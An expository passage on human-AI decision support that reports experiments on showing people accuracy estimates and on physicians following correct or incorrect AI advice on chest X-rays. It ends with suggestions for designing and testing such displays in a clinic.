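If a person makes the final decision, the estimates help only if they change what that person does. Ma and colleagues tested this in a larger experiment with the income-prediction task and the accuracy estimates described earlier. The 289 participants who gave valid responses were divided into five groups, and each participant judged 20 people. The AI system was right on 70% of the cases.

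| What participants saw | Accuracy | p-value against AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 72.1% | not reported |
| AI advice and its confidence | 72.0% | |
| AI advice and both estimated accuracies | 75.8% | 0.078 |
| AI advice first if the AI was likelier to be right, otherwise only after their own answer | 76.7% | 0.027 |
| Explanation without the AI's answer if the person was likelier to be right | 75.4% | 0.078 |

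Showing the AI system's confidence did not help. All three designs that used both parties' estimated accuracy did better than the confidence display, but the difference was statistically significant at the 0.05 level only for the design that changed the order of advice. Its advantage was 4.7 points, or about one more correct answer in 20. The three designs were within 1.3 points of each other, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

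The study also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the estimates, because no group always had to answer before seeing the AI system's advice. Answering first may help by itself, since about half of the participants in the changed-order group reported thinking harder when they had to.

People didn't always use the estimates they were shown. In the group that saw both, 15 participants (25%) ignored them and 19 (32%) followed whichever was higher. Some doubted that a program could estimate their ability. The participants were lay people guessing incomes, with a small bonus for doing well. Professionals may be more or less willing to accept an estimate that they are less accurate than a machine.

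RSNA's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was correct three-quarters of the time. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, while others saw a similar image from a past case.

| | Highlighted area | Similar past case |
|---|---|---|
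| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Highlighting led to better diagnoses when the advice was right but made no clear difference when the advice was wrong. With either kind of explanation, physicians who received wrong advice were wrong about three times in four. Physicians who saw highlighted areas tended to accept advice faster, whether or not it was correct.

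The similar cases in this experiment illustrated the diagnosis the AI system suggested, but didn't show how often the system had been right about such images. A typical picture of pneumonia can make a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia more convincing. The result is therefore a warning about showing similar cases alone, but it doesn't show how physicians would respond to seeing the system's accuracy on such cases.

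### What to put on the screen

For the 20 neighbours in the earlier example, a useful display could be as short as this:

| | Right on similar cases | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| You | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48% to 85% |
| AI system | 11 of 20 (55%) | 34% to 74% |

The counts matter because 70% looks the same whether it comes from 20 cases or 2,000. The ranges overlap, which is a reason not to treat the 15-point gap as established, although the paired comparison is the proper test of it. The label should show whether the figures cover only neighbours with the same verdict. If the data don't include cases like the one at hand, it should read "no estimate available".

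The display should also include a few of the neighbours, so that the user can judge how similar they are. Each should appear with the reader's verdict and the correct answer. The program should pick them by distance alone. If it picked only successes, the reader would look too reliable, and if it picked one success and one error, they would suggest an accuracy of 50%.

Results from Hou and colleagues and from Ma and colleagues support asking people for their own verdict before showing them the AI system's answer, at least when those people are likely to be right. Asking first also provides a record of their unaided verdict.

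None of these three experiments gave professionals an estimate of accuracy on similar cases, so a clinic that wants to display such estimates should test the display first. It could randomly assign clinicians to reconsider their verdicts with the AI system's answer alone, with the answer and the local estimates, or with neither. The third group would show how much reconsidering helps on its own. The clinic should report results separately for cases the AI system got wrong, because average accuracy can rise even as errors on those cases increase, as happened in the study of hoarse voices.
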